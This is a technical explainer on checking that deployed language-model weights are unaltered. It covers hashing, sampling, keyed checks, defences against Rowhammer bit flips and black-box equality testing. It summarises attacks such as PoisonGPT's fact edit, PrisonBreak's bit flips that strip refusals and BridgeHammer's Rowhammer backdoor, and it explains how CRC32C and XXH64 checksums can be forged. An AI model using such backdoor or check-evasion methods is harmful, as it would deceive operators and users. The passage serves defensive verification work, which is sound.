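Some loaders convert the weights to another numeric type, which changes their bytes. In hexadecimal, the value 1.0 is 3F80 in BF16, 3C00 in FP16, and 3F800000 in FP32. A server may also quantize the weights as it loads them.

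Some serving programs rearrange the weights without changing their values. Each attention layer in a language model multiplies the same input by three matrices, called query, key and value. Programs such as vLLM join these into one larger matrix so the GPU can do a single multiplication. Programs may also reorder the values within a matrix to suit a particular GPU, or add rows of zeros to reach a convenient size.

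Dividing a model among GPUs can also change the blocks. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of 16-bit weights, for example, occupies 134 MB, or 16,384 of Sentry's blocks, and each row fills exactly two blocks. If four GPUs take a quarter of the rows each, every GPU holds 4,096 complete blocks, and their digests match the originals. If the GPUs take a quarter of the columns each, each one gets 4,096 bytes of every row. A block in GPU memory then contains pieces of two rows, so none of the digests match.

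### Making the digests match

One remedy is to hash the weights in a canonical form (an agreed order and number type), however they are arranged in memory. Sentry's in-place version already does a simple form of this by using a table to find scattered tensors. A longer table could list the pieces of every joined or divided matrix, so that the threads read them in the original file's order and skip any added zeros.

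The checking program can verify weights that have been changed in GPU memory if it can undo the change. Converting BF16 to 32-bit format only adds 16 zero bits to each weight, which the program can drop. Quantization rounds the weights, so the program can't recover the original bytes. In that case, the GPU can hash each piece as it arrives, before quantizing it. The operator still has to trust the conversion code, but the check covers everything before the conversion.

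When a matrix is divided among GPUs, the blocks must be small enough that none is split between two GPUs. If eight GPUs share the columns of the matrix above, each holds 2,048 bytes of every row, so a block can be no larger than that. With a Merkle tree, the GPUs would have to gather their block digests in the right order, and for 554 GB of weights the digests total 8.7 GB. Lattice hashing avoids this because each GPU adds up the hashes of its own blocks and sends only the 2,048-byte total. The final digest is the same for four GPUs as for eight. However, lattice hashing requires roughly three times as much hashing, because each block needs an output as long as itself.

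A simpler remedy is to record digests of the loaded weights. The operator checks the files, loads them once on a trusted machine, hashes each tensor on each GPU and signs the list of hashes. Each new replica can then hash its own tensors and compare the results with that list. This handles quantization and any rearrangement without undoing them.

However, the list applies to only one setup. Changing the number of GPUs, the precision or the version of the serving program may require a new list. The operator, not the developer, signs the list, so the signature is convincing only to people who trust the operator to have loaded the right files.

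The third option is to convert the model before deployment and publish the recipe: the exact revision of the source, the conversion program and its settings. Anyone can check the source files against the developer's digests, run the conversion and see whether they get the same output. The converted files have their own digests. If the server loads those files without further changes, the weights in GPU memory will match the files, apart from how the server divides the weights.

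Two people following the recipe must get exactly the same bytes, and that isn't guaranteed. Simple rounding gives the same result everywhere, but some quantization methods choose their settings by running sample text through the model. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the last digits. A single weight that rounds the other way is enough to cause a mismatch. The developer can avoid the problem by running the conversion once and signing the output, as Amazon could do for each of Ergo's three versions, but customers then have to trust the developer's claim that the smaller model came from the larger one.

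## Checking only a sample of the weights

In Spoczynski and Melara's example, the company with 10,000 model variants would need about 20 hours to read them all from one fast drive. A sampling check reads only randomly chosen chunks of each variant. Reading 459 chunks of 1 MiB from each variant would total 4.8 TB. The company would then have a 99 percent chance of detecting a change to 1 percent of a variant's chunks, but only about a 1 percent chance of detecting a change to a single chunk.

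### Choosing the chunks

The operator needs the same trusted reference as for a full check, either a signed manifest of chunk digests or a signed Merkle root with an inclusion proof for each sampled chunk. The check then has four steps:

1. The operator freezes the copy, so that no program can write to it.
2. The operator compares the files' names and lengths with the manifest and hashes the small files in full, along with the headers of the safetensors files.
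3. A random-number generator picks k chunks.
4. The operator reads and hashes each one and compares the digest with the manifest's entry for that position. A single mismatch is enough to reject the copy.

The order of steps 1 and 3 matters. An attacker who knows the positions in advance can leave the chunks there unchanged and alter others, so the operator has to make a new, unpredictable choice for every check. If a program derives its random numbers from the date, for example, an attacker can predict the positions. The operator also has to run the check on a trusted machine, as with a full check.

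### How many chunks to read

Let f be the fraction of chunks that have changed. A randomly chosen chunk is unchanged with probability 1 − f, so k independent choices all miss the change with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of detecting it is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k, which gives k = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f).

If 1 percent of the chunks have changed and the operator wants a 99 percent chance of detection, k = ln(0.01) / ln(0.99) = 458.2, so 459 chunks are enough. They total 481 MB whether the model takes up 50 GB or 2.22 TB. Checking about three times as many chunks (1,375) lowers the chance of missing the change to one in a million.

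The formula allows the same chunk to come up twice. A sensible program never reads a chunk twice, which makes detection slightly more likely. If m of the model's N chunks have changed, the exact probability is

P = 1 − (N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with k fractions in the product.

When only one chunk has changed, nearly all the terms in the product cancel, leaving P = k/N. The 554 GB model has 528,336 chunks of 1 MiB, so a 99 percent chance of finding the changed one requires reading 523,053 of them, or 548 GB.

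Repeating a small sample doesn't help much. An operator who checks a fresh random sample of 459 chunks every night has only a 27 percent chance of finding a single changed chunk within a year. It's better to shuffle the list of chunks once, keep the order secret and work through it. At 18.5 GB a night, the operator reads the whole model every 30 days and finds any change that stays in place.

### Provable data possession

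Sampling checks of this kind come from research on cloud storage. A customer who uploads a large archive and deletes the local copy wants to know that the storage company still has it, preferably without downloading it again. Two groups published solutions in 2007.

*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes a method that lets the customer check the archive as often as they like while keeping only a small, fixed amount of data. Before the upload, the customer uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block, and stores the tags with the file. Later, the customer sends a random challenge that selects some of the blocks, and the company combines those blocks and their tags into one short proof. The tags are designed to let the customer verify this proof with the key, without the blocks themselves. The challenge and the proof can therefore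 be short, each only slightly longer than 1,000 bits.

In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer version of the work, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues give the example of a file with 10,000 blocks, 1 percent of them corrupted. Checking 460 blocks detects the corruption more than 99 percent of the time, in line with the formula above. They also warn that spot checks can't detect a loss as small as one byte.

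A customer could use the same method to check a company that hosts a model, but the result would be less informative. If the weights are public, the host can serve a different model and download the requested blocks from Hugging Face when challenged. The proof shows only that the host can obtain the right weights. To learn which weights produce the host's answers, the customer needs other evidence, such as spot checks on a record of the computation.

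### Hidden check blocks

In *PORs* (short for "proofs of retrievability"), Juels and Kaliski wanted the stronger guarantee that the customer can get the whole file back. They start with a simple scheme in which the customer hashes the file with several secret keys before uploading it and keeps the hashes. Later, the customer reveals one key and asks the company for the matching hash. This gives strong evidence, but the company has to read the entire file for every check, and the customer eventually runs out of unused hashes.

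Their main scheme encrypts the file and hides random blocks, called sentinels, among the encrypted data. Only the customer knows where they are. To run a check, the customer asks for the values at some of those positions. The company can't tell sentinels from data, so if it deletes a large part of the file, it deletes many sentinels too. If it corrupts 20 percent of the file, each sentinel the customer asks for has a one-in-five chance of revealing this, and the chance that none of 100 sentinels reveals it is 0.8^100, or about two in ten billion.

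Sentinels don't suit a model that the host has to run, because the host needs the decrypted weights without the sentinels and so learns which blocks were sentinels. Chunk digests avoid this problem because every chunk can serve as a test.

### Why error correction doesn't protect a loaded model

Juels and Kaliski also consider a company that corrupts three random bits. Sentinels typically make up about 2 percent of the file, so the customer will probably not notice the change. The customer can still recover the file, because the scheme adds error-correcting data before the upload. The sentinels and this extra data make the file about 15 percent larger.

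The Reed–Solomon code, a kind of error-correcting code, works on groups of blocks. For example, the customer can compute eight check blocks from 100 blocks of data. Any 100 of these 108 blocks are enough to rebuild the data, so an attacker has to destroy at least nine blocks in the same group to make any of it unrecoverable.

That would be easy if the attacker could see which blocks belong together. Ateniese and colleagues therefore use a secret key to assign the blocks to groups at random, and they encrypt and shuffle the check blocks. The attacker now has to destroy blocks blindly until nine happen to fall in one group. They write the chance of a successful attack as

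P(attack) = P(damage) × (1 − P(detect)).

If the attacker destroys only a few blocks, the customer can repair the file, so the first factor is close to zero. If the attacker destroys many, a sampling check will detect the damage, so the second factor is close to zero. With settings that Ateniese and colleagues consider reasonable, error correction reduces the risk from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion.

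None of this protects a model that a server loads directly, because error correction repairs a file only when someone runs the decoder, and model loaders don't. In the layout that Ateniese and colleagues prefer, the original data come first and the check blocks follow, so a loader could read the weights as usual and ignore the rest. If an attacker alters one chunk and the sample misses it, nobody knows to run the decoder, and the loader copies the altered weights to the GPU even though the check blocks contain enough information to undo the change.

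Comparing every group with its check blocks before loading requires reading the entire model, so the operator might as well hash it.

### How small a harmful change can be

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for changing a model's answers about a particular fact by editing one matrix in one layer. Mithril Security, an AI security company, used it in 2023 to make PoisonGPT, an altered copy of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J that named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. On a benchmark the company ran, the copy's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's.

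The edited matrix has 67 million weights, which take up 134 MB at 16 bits each. That is about 1.1 percent of GPT-J, so 459 samples would detect the edit 99 percent of the time. A matrix of the same size is only 0.024 percent of a 554 GB model, so the same number of samples would detect the edit about 11 percent of the time. A fixed number of samples is therefore less likely to detect an edit of this size in a larger model.

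Much smaller changes can also do damage. In *PrisonBreak* (2024), Coalson, Woo and colleagues changed fewer than 25 bits per model to make language models comply with harmful requests they had been trained to refuse. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set one weight of Llama-7B to zero, after which the model could no longer write meaningful text and did no better than guessing on standard tests.

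The effect of changing one bit depends heavily on which bit it is. Suppose a weight stored in BF16 has the value 0.015625. Flipping its lowest bit gives 0.015747, which is unlikely to matter. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives about 5 × 10^36, which can easily ruin every answer.

An operator will notice a ruined model after a few test questions. But a model whose only change is that it no longer refuses requests, or that it gives one false answer, can pass both ordinary quality tests and the sampling check.

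### Which faults a sample catches

The next table shows how many 1 MiB chunks an operator has to read from the 554 GB model for a 99 percent chance of detecting various faults.

| Fault | Share of chunks changed | Chunks to read |
|---|---|---|
| Different model or different precision | nearly 100% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole model | nearly 100% | 1 |
| Last tenth of a download missing, with zeros in its place | 10% | 44 |
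| Fine-tuning of three layers out of 60 | 5% | 90 |
| One of 64 equal shards from an older release | 1.6% | 293 |
| Edit to one 134 MB matrix | 0.024% | about 18,700 |
| Changes to 25 bits, each in a different chunk | 0.005% | about 89,000 |
| Change to one weight | 0.0002% | 523,053 |

Sampling is very good at catching mix-ups. Checking a few hundred chunks will reveal a wrong version, an undisclosed quantization or a badly interrupted download. If a file stops early, the operator doesn't need to sample, because the length is wrong. The zeros in the third row come from download programs that reserve the file's full length before they start.

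The operator can do better by checking at least one chunk from every tensor. This is certain to detect a change that reaches every chunk of a tensor, however small the tensor is. In a model with 60 layers, 256 experts per layer and three matrices per expert, the experts would require 46,080 chunks, which total only 189 MB at 4 KiB each. The check would probably catch an edit like PoisonGPT's, because that method alters weights throughout the matrix. But an attacker who knows about the check could confine a change to part of a tensor, and changes to single weights would still usually go undetected.

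### Random reads take longer than their size suggests

A drive takes some time to start each read, and a sample consists of many short reads in different places. If t is the starting time, c is the chunk size and r is the rate at which the drive reads continuous data, reading k chunks one at a time takes k × (t + c/r).

The table below compares a 1 percent sample with a full read of the 554 GB model. It assumes 0.1 milliseconds per request and 7 GB/s for a fast NVMe drive, and 10 milliseconds per request and 0.25 GB/s for a hard disk. These are typical values rather than measurements.

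| Drive | 1% sample, 1 MiB chunks | 1% sample, 4 KiB chunks | Full read |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVMe | 1.3 s | 136 s | 79 s |
| Hard disk | 75 s | 3.8 hours | 37 minutes |

With 4 KiB chunks, reading 1 percent of the model takes longer than reading all of it. An NVMe drive can handle many requests at once, and keeping 32 in progress could cut the time to read the sample from 136 seconds to about four. A hard disk has to move its arm for each read, so sorting the reads by position helps a little, but using large chunks helps more.

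In tests by Ateniese and colleagues, sampling also reduced the verification time by less than it reduced the amount of data read. Their program verified a 64 MB file in about 0.4 seconds with sampling and 1.8 seconds without, so sampling was about 4.5 times as fast. If the blocks were 4 KiB, a 460-block sample would be less than 3 percent of the file. The times include cryptography as well as reading, so slow random reads are only one possible explanation for the difference.

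Small chunks still have an advantage when the change is concentrated in one place. Finding the edited 134 MB matrix takes about 19,000 samples with either chunk size, because the matrix is the same fraction of the model. Those samples total 20 GB with 1 MiB chunks but only 78 MB with 4 KiB chunks, which an NVMe drive can read in two seconds even with one request at a time. The digest list for 4 KiB chunks would be 4.3 GB, so the operator would instead use a signed root and inclusion proofs, which total about 17 MB for 19,000 samples.

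Sampling makes more sense for files that stay in storage than for a model that a server is about to load, because the server can hash all the weights during loading without adding any time.

### The Stable Diffusion web UI's first model hash

The detection formula applies only if the sample is random. The Stable Diffusion web UI, a popular program for generating images, originally computed its "model hash" from a fixed sample of the file. Its users exchanged thousands of models and quoted this hash alongside their images so that others could find the right file.

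In an early version of the source file *sd models*, the program computed the hash by skipping the first 1,048,576 bytes of the model file, hashing the next 65,536 bytes with SHA-256 and keeping the first eight hexadecimal digits. For a 4 GB model, that covers 0.0016 percent of the file. Because the program always read the same part of the file, repeating the check could not detect a change elsewhere.

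Users began to find different models with the same hash, probably because the models contained the same bytes in the part of the file that was hashed. People had made many of them by fine-tuning or merging the same few originals, which can leave parts of the file unchanged. Coincidence is a less likely explanation. Eight hexadecimal digits allow 4.3 billion values, so even among 10,000 unrelated models there is only about a 1 percent chance that any two match.

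The program's main developer, AUTOMATIC, switched to hashing the whole file with SHA-256 on 14 January 2023, in *change hash to sha256*. A later version of *sd models* also keeps the old hash function so that old references still work. A comment there describes the old hash as "prone to collisions".

In *My model hash is different from others with the identical model*, tintinbananas asked why a downloaded model had the hash 0873291ac5 when other people's posts gave a87fd7da. Another user explained that the file was correct and that the two values were its new and old hashes.

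The new short form is the first ten hexadecimal digits of the SHA-256 digest. It covers the whole file, but 40 bits are too few to stop an attacker. Finding a match takes about 2^40 attempts, and an attacker who varies only the last few bytes of the file has to hash only two 64-byte blocks per attempt. At Sentry's estimated 68 GB/s, one GPU could find a match in about 35 minutes. Users worried about tampering should compare all 64 digits, which the program also stores.

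A full hash takes longer, so AUTOMATIC's change also saves each digest and reuses it if the file's modification date is no later than the one on record. Even without an attacker, the program will show the previous model's digest if a user replaces a model with a different file that has the same name and an older date. AUTOMATIC later added an option to skip the calculation (*add --no-hashing*), presumably because some users found it too slow.

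### Other hashes that leave out the weights

Other tools also use the term "model hash" for values computed from few or none of the weights. DiffSynth-Studio, a toolkit for image models, computes a hash in *diffsynth.core.loader* from only the tensors' names and shapes. It uses the hash to recognise what type of model a file contains, so a fine-tuned copy with the same tensor names and shapes has the same hash as the original. Lib.rs' *hash4lf* (2023), a general tool for hashing large files quickly, reads only a small portion of each file, and its documentation warns against using it for "file verification or integrity monitoring". *ModelHash*, from the image-model sharing site Civitai, returns several short identifiers along with SHA-256 and BLAKE3, so users can choose a digest of the full file.

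TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, can produce a fingerprint for models in its SavedModel format. According to TensorFlow's *tf.saved_model.experimental.Fingerprint* (2024), four 64-bit hashes together identify a model. The documentation doesn't explain what goes into `checkpoint_hash`, the one that might be expected to cover the weights.

The hash in a SavedModel's fingerprint probably covers only the checkpoint's index, since the function that computes it is called `HashCheckpointIndexFile`. This small file lists each variable's shape, its position, and a 32-bit checksum of its data. TensorFlow keeps the weights themselves in separate data files. If the hash does cover only the index, someone could alter the weights without changing the fingerprint. The checksums would normally reveal accidental damage when TensorFlow loads the variable, but they don't stop an attacker. An operator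 verifying a SavedModel should therefore hash the data files as well.

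## Checksums and secret-keyed checks

A checksum covers every byte of the weights, unlike a sample, and one processor core can compute it at least five times as fast as SHA-256. However, it lacks SHA-256's protection against attackers. Adding a secret key restores much of that protection with little extra computation, but anyone who holds the key can forge the result. Keyed checks therefore suit an operator rechecking its own servers better than a developer publishing a model.

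### CRC32C and xxHash

CRC32C treats the data as one long binary number and divides it by a fixed 33-bit number, using XOR (addition without carrying) at each step. The 32-bit remainder is the checksum. Intel processors have an instruction for this that handles 8 bytes at a time and takes three clock cycles to finish, so a single sequence, where each step waits for the last, runs at about 10.7 GB/s at 4 GHz. A core can start a new instruction every cycle, so a program that works on three parts of a file at once can approach 32 GB/s. xxHash is a family of fast functions built mainly from multiplications and bit rotations. Its 64-bit version, XXH64, typically runs at 10 to 20 GB/s per core.

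A checksum running at 10.7 GB/s on one core can process 554 GB of weights in 52 seconds, faster than a 7 GB/s drive can deliver them. Four cores running SHA-256 can also keep up with that drive. For an operator who checks the weights during loading, the checksum therefore saves only three cores for a little over a minute, which is a poor reason to give up protection against attackers.

Both functions are very good at catching accidental damage. Random damage leaves a 32-bit checksum unchanged about once in 4.3 billion cases, and a 64-bit one far less often. CRC32C is also guaranteed to detect any change of one, two or three bits in data up to 268 MB long, which is enough for the 134 MB matrices in earlier examples.

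An attacker can defeat CRC32C with simple algebra. Flipping a particular bit of the file always flips the same bits of the checksum, whatever the rest of the file contains. After planting a backdoor, the attacker picks, say, 64 other weights and works out how the lowest bit of each affects the checksum. The attacker then solves 32 equations to find which of those bits to flip to restore the original checksum, which usually changes about 16 weights by a tiny amount. Signing the checksum doesn't help, because the altered file has the same checksum as the original.

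XXH64 lacks that simple pattern, but an attacker can still change weights without changing the checksum because its main steps are reversible. It reads the data in four lanes, 8 bytes at a time, and the attacker can calculate which 8 bytes will return an altered lane to its original state. Those bytes replace four 16-bit weights with values the attacker can't choose. About half of all BF16 values are smaller than 1 in magnitude, so an attacker who tries about 16 slightly different changes elsewhere will usually find one that makes all four replacements small enough to do little harm.

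Several model tools use these functions. When PyTorch saves a model, it writes a CRC32 for each record by default. CRC32 is an older relative of CRC32C that uses a different divisor, and Intel's instruction doesn't support it. Users can turn the checksum off, presumably because computing it slows down saving. It helps only if the loading program recomputes it, so an operator who relies on it should confirm that theirs does. TensorFlow's checkpoint index uses CRC32C. llama.cpp offers XXH64 mainly so its maintainers can run fast automated tests.

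### Adding a secret key

With a public function, attackers can test billions of altered models on their own machines and deliver only one that passes. If the function depends on a key they don't know, they can't run these tests and have to submit each attempt to the operator, who will probably notice the first failure. The function can therefore be much simpler than SHA-256 and its output much shorter. This is why CVM-Store can use a fast cipher.

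A keyed code can't replace a signed digest. If Amazon gave every Ergo user the key, any of them could alter the weights and compute a valid code for the altered files. An operator can use both by checking the files once against the developer's signed SHA-256 digests, then choosing a secret key and computing a keyed code for later checks.

The operator must also keep the key from whoever might alter the weights. A customer can't give the key to a host they distrust, because the host could use it to compute the right answer from a clean copy of the weights.

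### A random linear check

One keyed check multiplies each matrix W by a secret random vector r and stores the result, s = Wr. Later, the operator multiplies the matrix in memory by the same r and compares the result with s. Rūsiņš Freivalds introduced the idea in the 1970s as a quick way to check the product of two matrices.

Take W = [[3, 1], [2, 5]] and r = (4, 6), and work modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7:

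- First row: 3 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 18, which leaves 4
- Second row: 2 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 38, which leaves 3

The operator stores s = (4, 3). If someone changes the 5 to a 6, the second row gives 2 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 44, which leaves a remainder of 2. The result is now (4, 2), so the check detects the change. But if someone replaces the first row with (6, 6), that row gives 6 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. The check misses this change because the result is still (4, 3).

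The check misses a change to a row when the differences, multiplied by the matching entries of r, add up to zero modulo 7. Here the differences are (3, 5), and 3 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 42, a multiple of 7. If the weight in one column has changed and all the other entries of r are fixed, exactly one of the seven possible values for that column's entry makes the total zero, so the chance of a miss is 1/7. With a prime p in place of 7, the chance is 1/p, or about one in 2.1 billion for p = 2^31 − 1. Using a second independent vector squares this probability. The prime must also be larger than the range of the weights, because the check can't detect a change by a multiple of the prime, such as from 3 to 10 modulo 7.

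These odds apply only if the attacker doesn't know r. Someone who knows that r = (4, 6) can add 1 to the first weight in a row and 4 to the second, which adds 4 + 24 = 28 and leaves the result unchanged. The vector s has to stay secret too, because many models are public and an attacker who has both W and s can solve Wr = s for r. In the example, this means solving two equations with two unknowns. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix gives 8,192 equations, which a computer can still solve quickly.

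The arithmetic must be exact, which rules out floating-point numbers. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction is done first. Since the order can vary on a GPU, an unchanged matrix could give a different result from the stored one. Allowing a small tolerance would avoid false alarms but also let small changes through. The program should instead treat the bits of each weight as an integer. The BF16 value 1.0, for example, becomes 16,256. Multiplying a 16-bit number by a 31-bit one gives at most 47 bits, so a row of 8,192 products adds up to less than 2^60. The total fits in a 64-bit integer, and the program needs to take the remainder only once per row.

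The linear check takes one multiplication and one addition per 16-bit weight, while SHA-256 takes about 50 operations. A GPU may need several instructions for a multiplication this wide. The vectors r and s take only 32 KB each for a 134 MB matrix.

The method reduces computation but not the amount of data read, so it helps more with weights in GPU memory than with files on a drive. At the RTX A6000's memory bandwidth of 768 GB/s, reading 69 GB takes at least 0.09 seconds, while hashing it with SHA-256 takes about one second at the rate estimated for Sentry.

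Inference has to read the weights anyway, so a related check tests the result of a matrix multiplication instead of reading the weights separately. Before deployment, the operator picks a secret vector u and stores t = uW. When the GPU later multiplies the matrix by an input x to get y = Wx, u·y should equal t·x. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, the check takes about 16,000 multiplications per input, compared with 67 million to recompute Wx.

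This kind of check is exact only when the model computes with integers, as some quantized models do. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tests similar checks on an NVIDIA H100. One scheme it compares keeps a checksum modulo 239 for each output tile, which can detect an error but not correct it. These schemes target hardware faults rather than attackers.

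### Bit flips in GPU memory

Fast checks are most useful for weights that stay in memory for days. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. Attackers can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to flip bits in data they have no permission to write.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an A6000 with error correction turned off. The attacker ran ordinary programs on a GPU shared with the victim. The researchers found only eight bit flips in the part of the memory they tested, but a single flip in the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image-recognition model, from 80 percent to below 0.1 percent. Flips in the bits that hold a weight's less significant digits had almost no effect.

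NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting memory (ECC), which would have stopped GPUHammer. In September 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues) reported a much stronger attack on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs. On the A6000, it produced about 7,000 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer. With ECC on, it still crashed the GPU about once an hour and allowed an ordinary program to take full control of the host computer. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August.

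The attack did not work on the tested GPUs with HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which servers for the largest models generally use. Those servers may still be vulnerable, since GPUHammer also failed on some cards and a better attack might succeed.

### What error-correcting memory covers

The ECC on these workstation GPUs appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two. Three or more flips can look like a single error somewhere else, so the hardware may "correct" the wrong bit and pass on damaged data without a warning. GPUThor reports 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three in the memory tested. After detecting a double error, the GPU kept using the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds before it stopped the program.

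ECC deals well with ordinary faults that flip an isolated bit, and it works on every read. It is normally turned off on the A6000, so the operator has to enable it. It takes up about 6 percent of that GPU's memory, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3 to 10 percent for machine-learning programs in the GPUHammer tests. HBM chips such as those in the A100 and H100 have error correction built in.

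ECC does not check whether the weights were correct when they were written to memory. The hardware computes the extra byte from whatever a program writes, so if a faulty loader or an attacker writes altered weights, ECC will protect the altered version. A digest or keyed code computed from the verified model would reveal the difference.

### RADAR and HASHTAG

Two defences from 2021 repeatedly check the weights of small image-recognition models while the models run. Both target an attack that uses a model's gradients, which measure how strongly each weight affects the model's errors, to find the few bits that do the most damage when flipped. Flipping ten of these bits reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from about 70 percent to 0.18 percent.

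*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 90 percent of the flips chosen by this attack hit the highest bit of an 8-bit weight, which changes the weight by 128. Its method groups weights from different parts of a layer and uses a secret key to decide whether to add or subtract each one. It then stores two bits of the total M, one recording whether ⌊M/128⌋ is odd and the other whether ⌊M/256⌋ is odd. If M is 300, for example, these values are 2 and 1, so only the second is odd. A flip that lowers M to 172 changes them to 1 and 0, so both stored bits change.

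*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) instead computes an 8-bit Pearson hash of each protected layer. The hash starts with a number h and a table T that contains the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. For each byte x, it replaces h with T[h XOR x]. A secret rule determines the order in which it reads the weights. Changing one byte always changes the hash, because different inputs to T never give the same output. If two or more bytes change, the hash stays the same about once in 256 times.

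| | RADAR | HASHTAG |
|---|---|---|
| Layers checked | All | The 1 to 5 most sensitive |
| Models tested | ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 | VGG11, ResNet-20, AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2 |
| Detection | 9.6 of 10 flips on ResNet-18 | Every attack |
| Extra running time | 5.3% on ResNet-20, 1.8% on ResNet-18 | Under 1% |
| Stored check data | 8.2 KB and 5.6 KB | Up to 1.3 KB |

RADAR reports an overhead below 1 percent in its abstract, but that figure excludes the step that mixes weights from different parts of a layer to improve detection. With that step included, the check added 0.06 seconds to ResNet-18's running time of 3.27 seconds on a simulated processor. A conventional CRC added 0.32 seconds, or about 10 percent. When RADAR finds a damaged group of weights, it can set them all to zero. With groups of 512 weights, this brought ResNet-18's accuracy back to about 61 percent.

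Two highest-bit flips in the same group cancel about half the time, and RADAR then misses both. A flip of the lowest bit changes the total by only 1, so it alters the bits of the total that RADAR stores in only about one in 128 cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their check is weaker on lower bits, but argue that an attacker would need many more flips there. On ResNet-20, attacking the second-highest bit instead of the highest raised the number of flips needed from 10 to about 30.

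Javaheripi and Koushanfar criticise RADAR for missing some even numbers of bit flips and say their method, HASHTAG, runs at least 175 times as fast. They compare the two checks' run times as percentages of inference time, and the same check takes up a smaller percentage when the model is slower. Their ResNet-18 took 20.9 seconds per inference on a CPU, over six times as long as RADAR's. HASHTAG also covered only seven or eight layers in this test, while RADAR covered all of them.

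The perfect detection rate in the table was measured against a standard attack that doesn't try to avoid the layers HASHTAG checks, even though HASHTAG's threat model assumes that the attacker knows which layers those are. An attacker who flipped bits only in other layers would never trigger the alarm, but might need more flips.

### Scaling up to language models

The largest model in either paper, AlexNet, has about 61 million weights, while Ergo has 18,000 times as many. RADAR keeps its check data on the processor chip, where Rowhammer can't reach it. For 554 GB of 8-bit weights in groups of 512, that data would take up 271 MB, more than five times the H100's 50 MB on-chip cache. HASHTAG is fast mainly because it skips most of the model. Its Pearson hash processes less than 1 GB/s per core, slower than SHA-256, because each byte has to wait for the previous byte's table lookup. Hashing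 one layer of a 60-layer, 554 GB model would take more than nine seconds.

*BitHydra* (2025), a paper on attacking language models, objects that methods like these often have substantial overhead on such models. *SilentStriker* (2025) calls scanning billions of parameters "prohibitively expensive". The overhead depends on how often the operator scans the weights. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB, which a GPU could hash in about 0.2 seconds at Sentry's estimated rate. Hashing it before every token would slow generation more than tenfold, since an A6000 can read the weights for each token in 18 milliseconds. Hashing it once a minute would use about 0.3 percent of the GPU's time, and a linear check could use less, but the model might give wrong answers for up to a minute before the operator finds out.

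RADAR and HASHTAG also leave out random bit flips, on the grounds that they rarely do much harm. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that random flips severely damaged OPT-125M, a small language model, in 26 of 500 trials. The error rate was extremely high, at about 200,000 flipped bits per trial, estimated from the model's number of weights. But the paper found single flips that could cause such failures, so an operator can't assume that an isolated fault is harmless.

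*BridgeHammer* (2026) describes a Rowhammer attack that plants a backdoor in a model running on a graphics processor built into the CPU. The paper also tests a defence that hashes the weights with SHA-256 in the memory both processors share, just before inference begins. The check caught the altered weights, but it runs only once per deployment, so it would miss any bits flipped later.

Bit flips can affect the KV cache as well as the weights. This cache holds a language model's intermediate results for text it has already read, and a server may reuse parts of it for several users. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes separate checksums for the cache. The CPU checks each block before the GPU uses it, which leaves a short gap between check and use and, on a separate graphics card, requires sending the block across the PCIe link. The researchers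 offered a patch to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

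## Checking a model whose weights cannot be read

A customer of a hosted model can only send prompts, so they can't use hashes or keyed checks. Some providers may also publish a commitment, a short value (such as a Merkle root) that ties them to one set of weights without revealing those weights.

Answers alone can't show that two sets of weights are identical. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, changes the digests of the model's files but leaves its answers the same apart from rounding. A customer can therefore learn from answers, at most, that the hosted model behaves like the right one. With a commitment to the weights, the provider can also show that a particular answer was computed with them.

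### Inputs that react to small changes

*VerIDeep* (2018) describes a test for a customer who uploads a neural network to a cloud provider and keeps a copy. A small change to the weights doesn't change the answer for most inputs, so the customer uses the copy to construct sensitive samples, which are inputs whose answers do change. Changing the weights θ by a small amount Δθ changes the output f by about (∂f/∂θ) · Δθ, so the customer looks for inputs where the derivative is large. The customer records the correct outputs, sends the same inputs to the provider and compares the results.

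Suppose a model has one weight, w = 0.80. It multiplies its input by w and answers "cat" if the result is above 0.5. An attacker changes w to 0.79. With an input of 1, the result drops from 0.80 to 0.79, which the customer will notice only if the provider returns the number as well as the label. With an input of 0.63, the result drops from 0.504 to 0.498, so the label changes.

This is harder with a large language model. In Ergo, for example, a test token reveals nothing about changes to the 248 experts it skips in each layer. A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test inputs and send them to the correct model. A pass shows only that the model's behaviour matched on the inputs tested.

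### Comparing many answers

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same weights can answer one prompt in different ways. An auditor therefore has to compare distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a way to do this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor collects answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, and computes a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

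MMD² = average similarity within the provider's answers + average similarity within the copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

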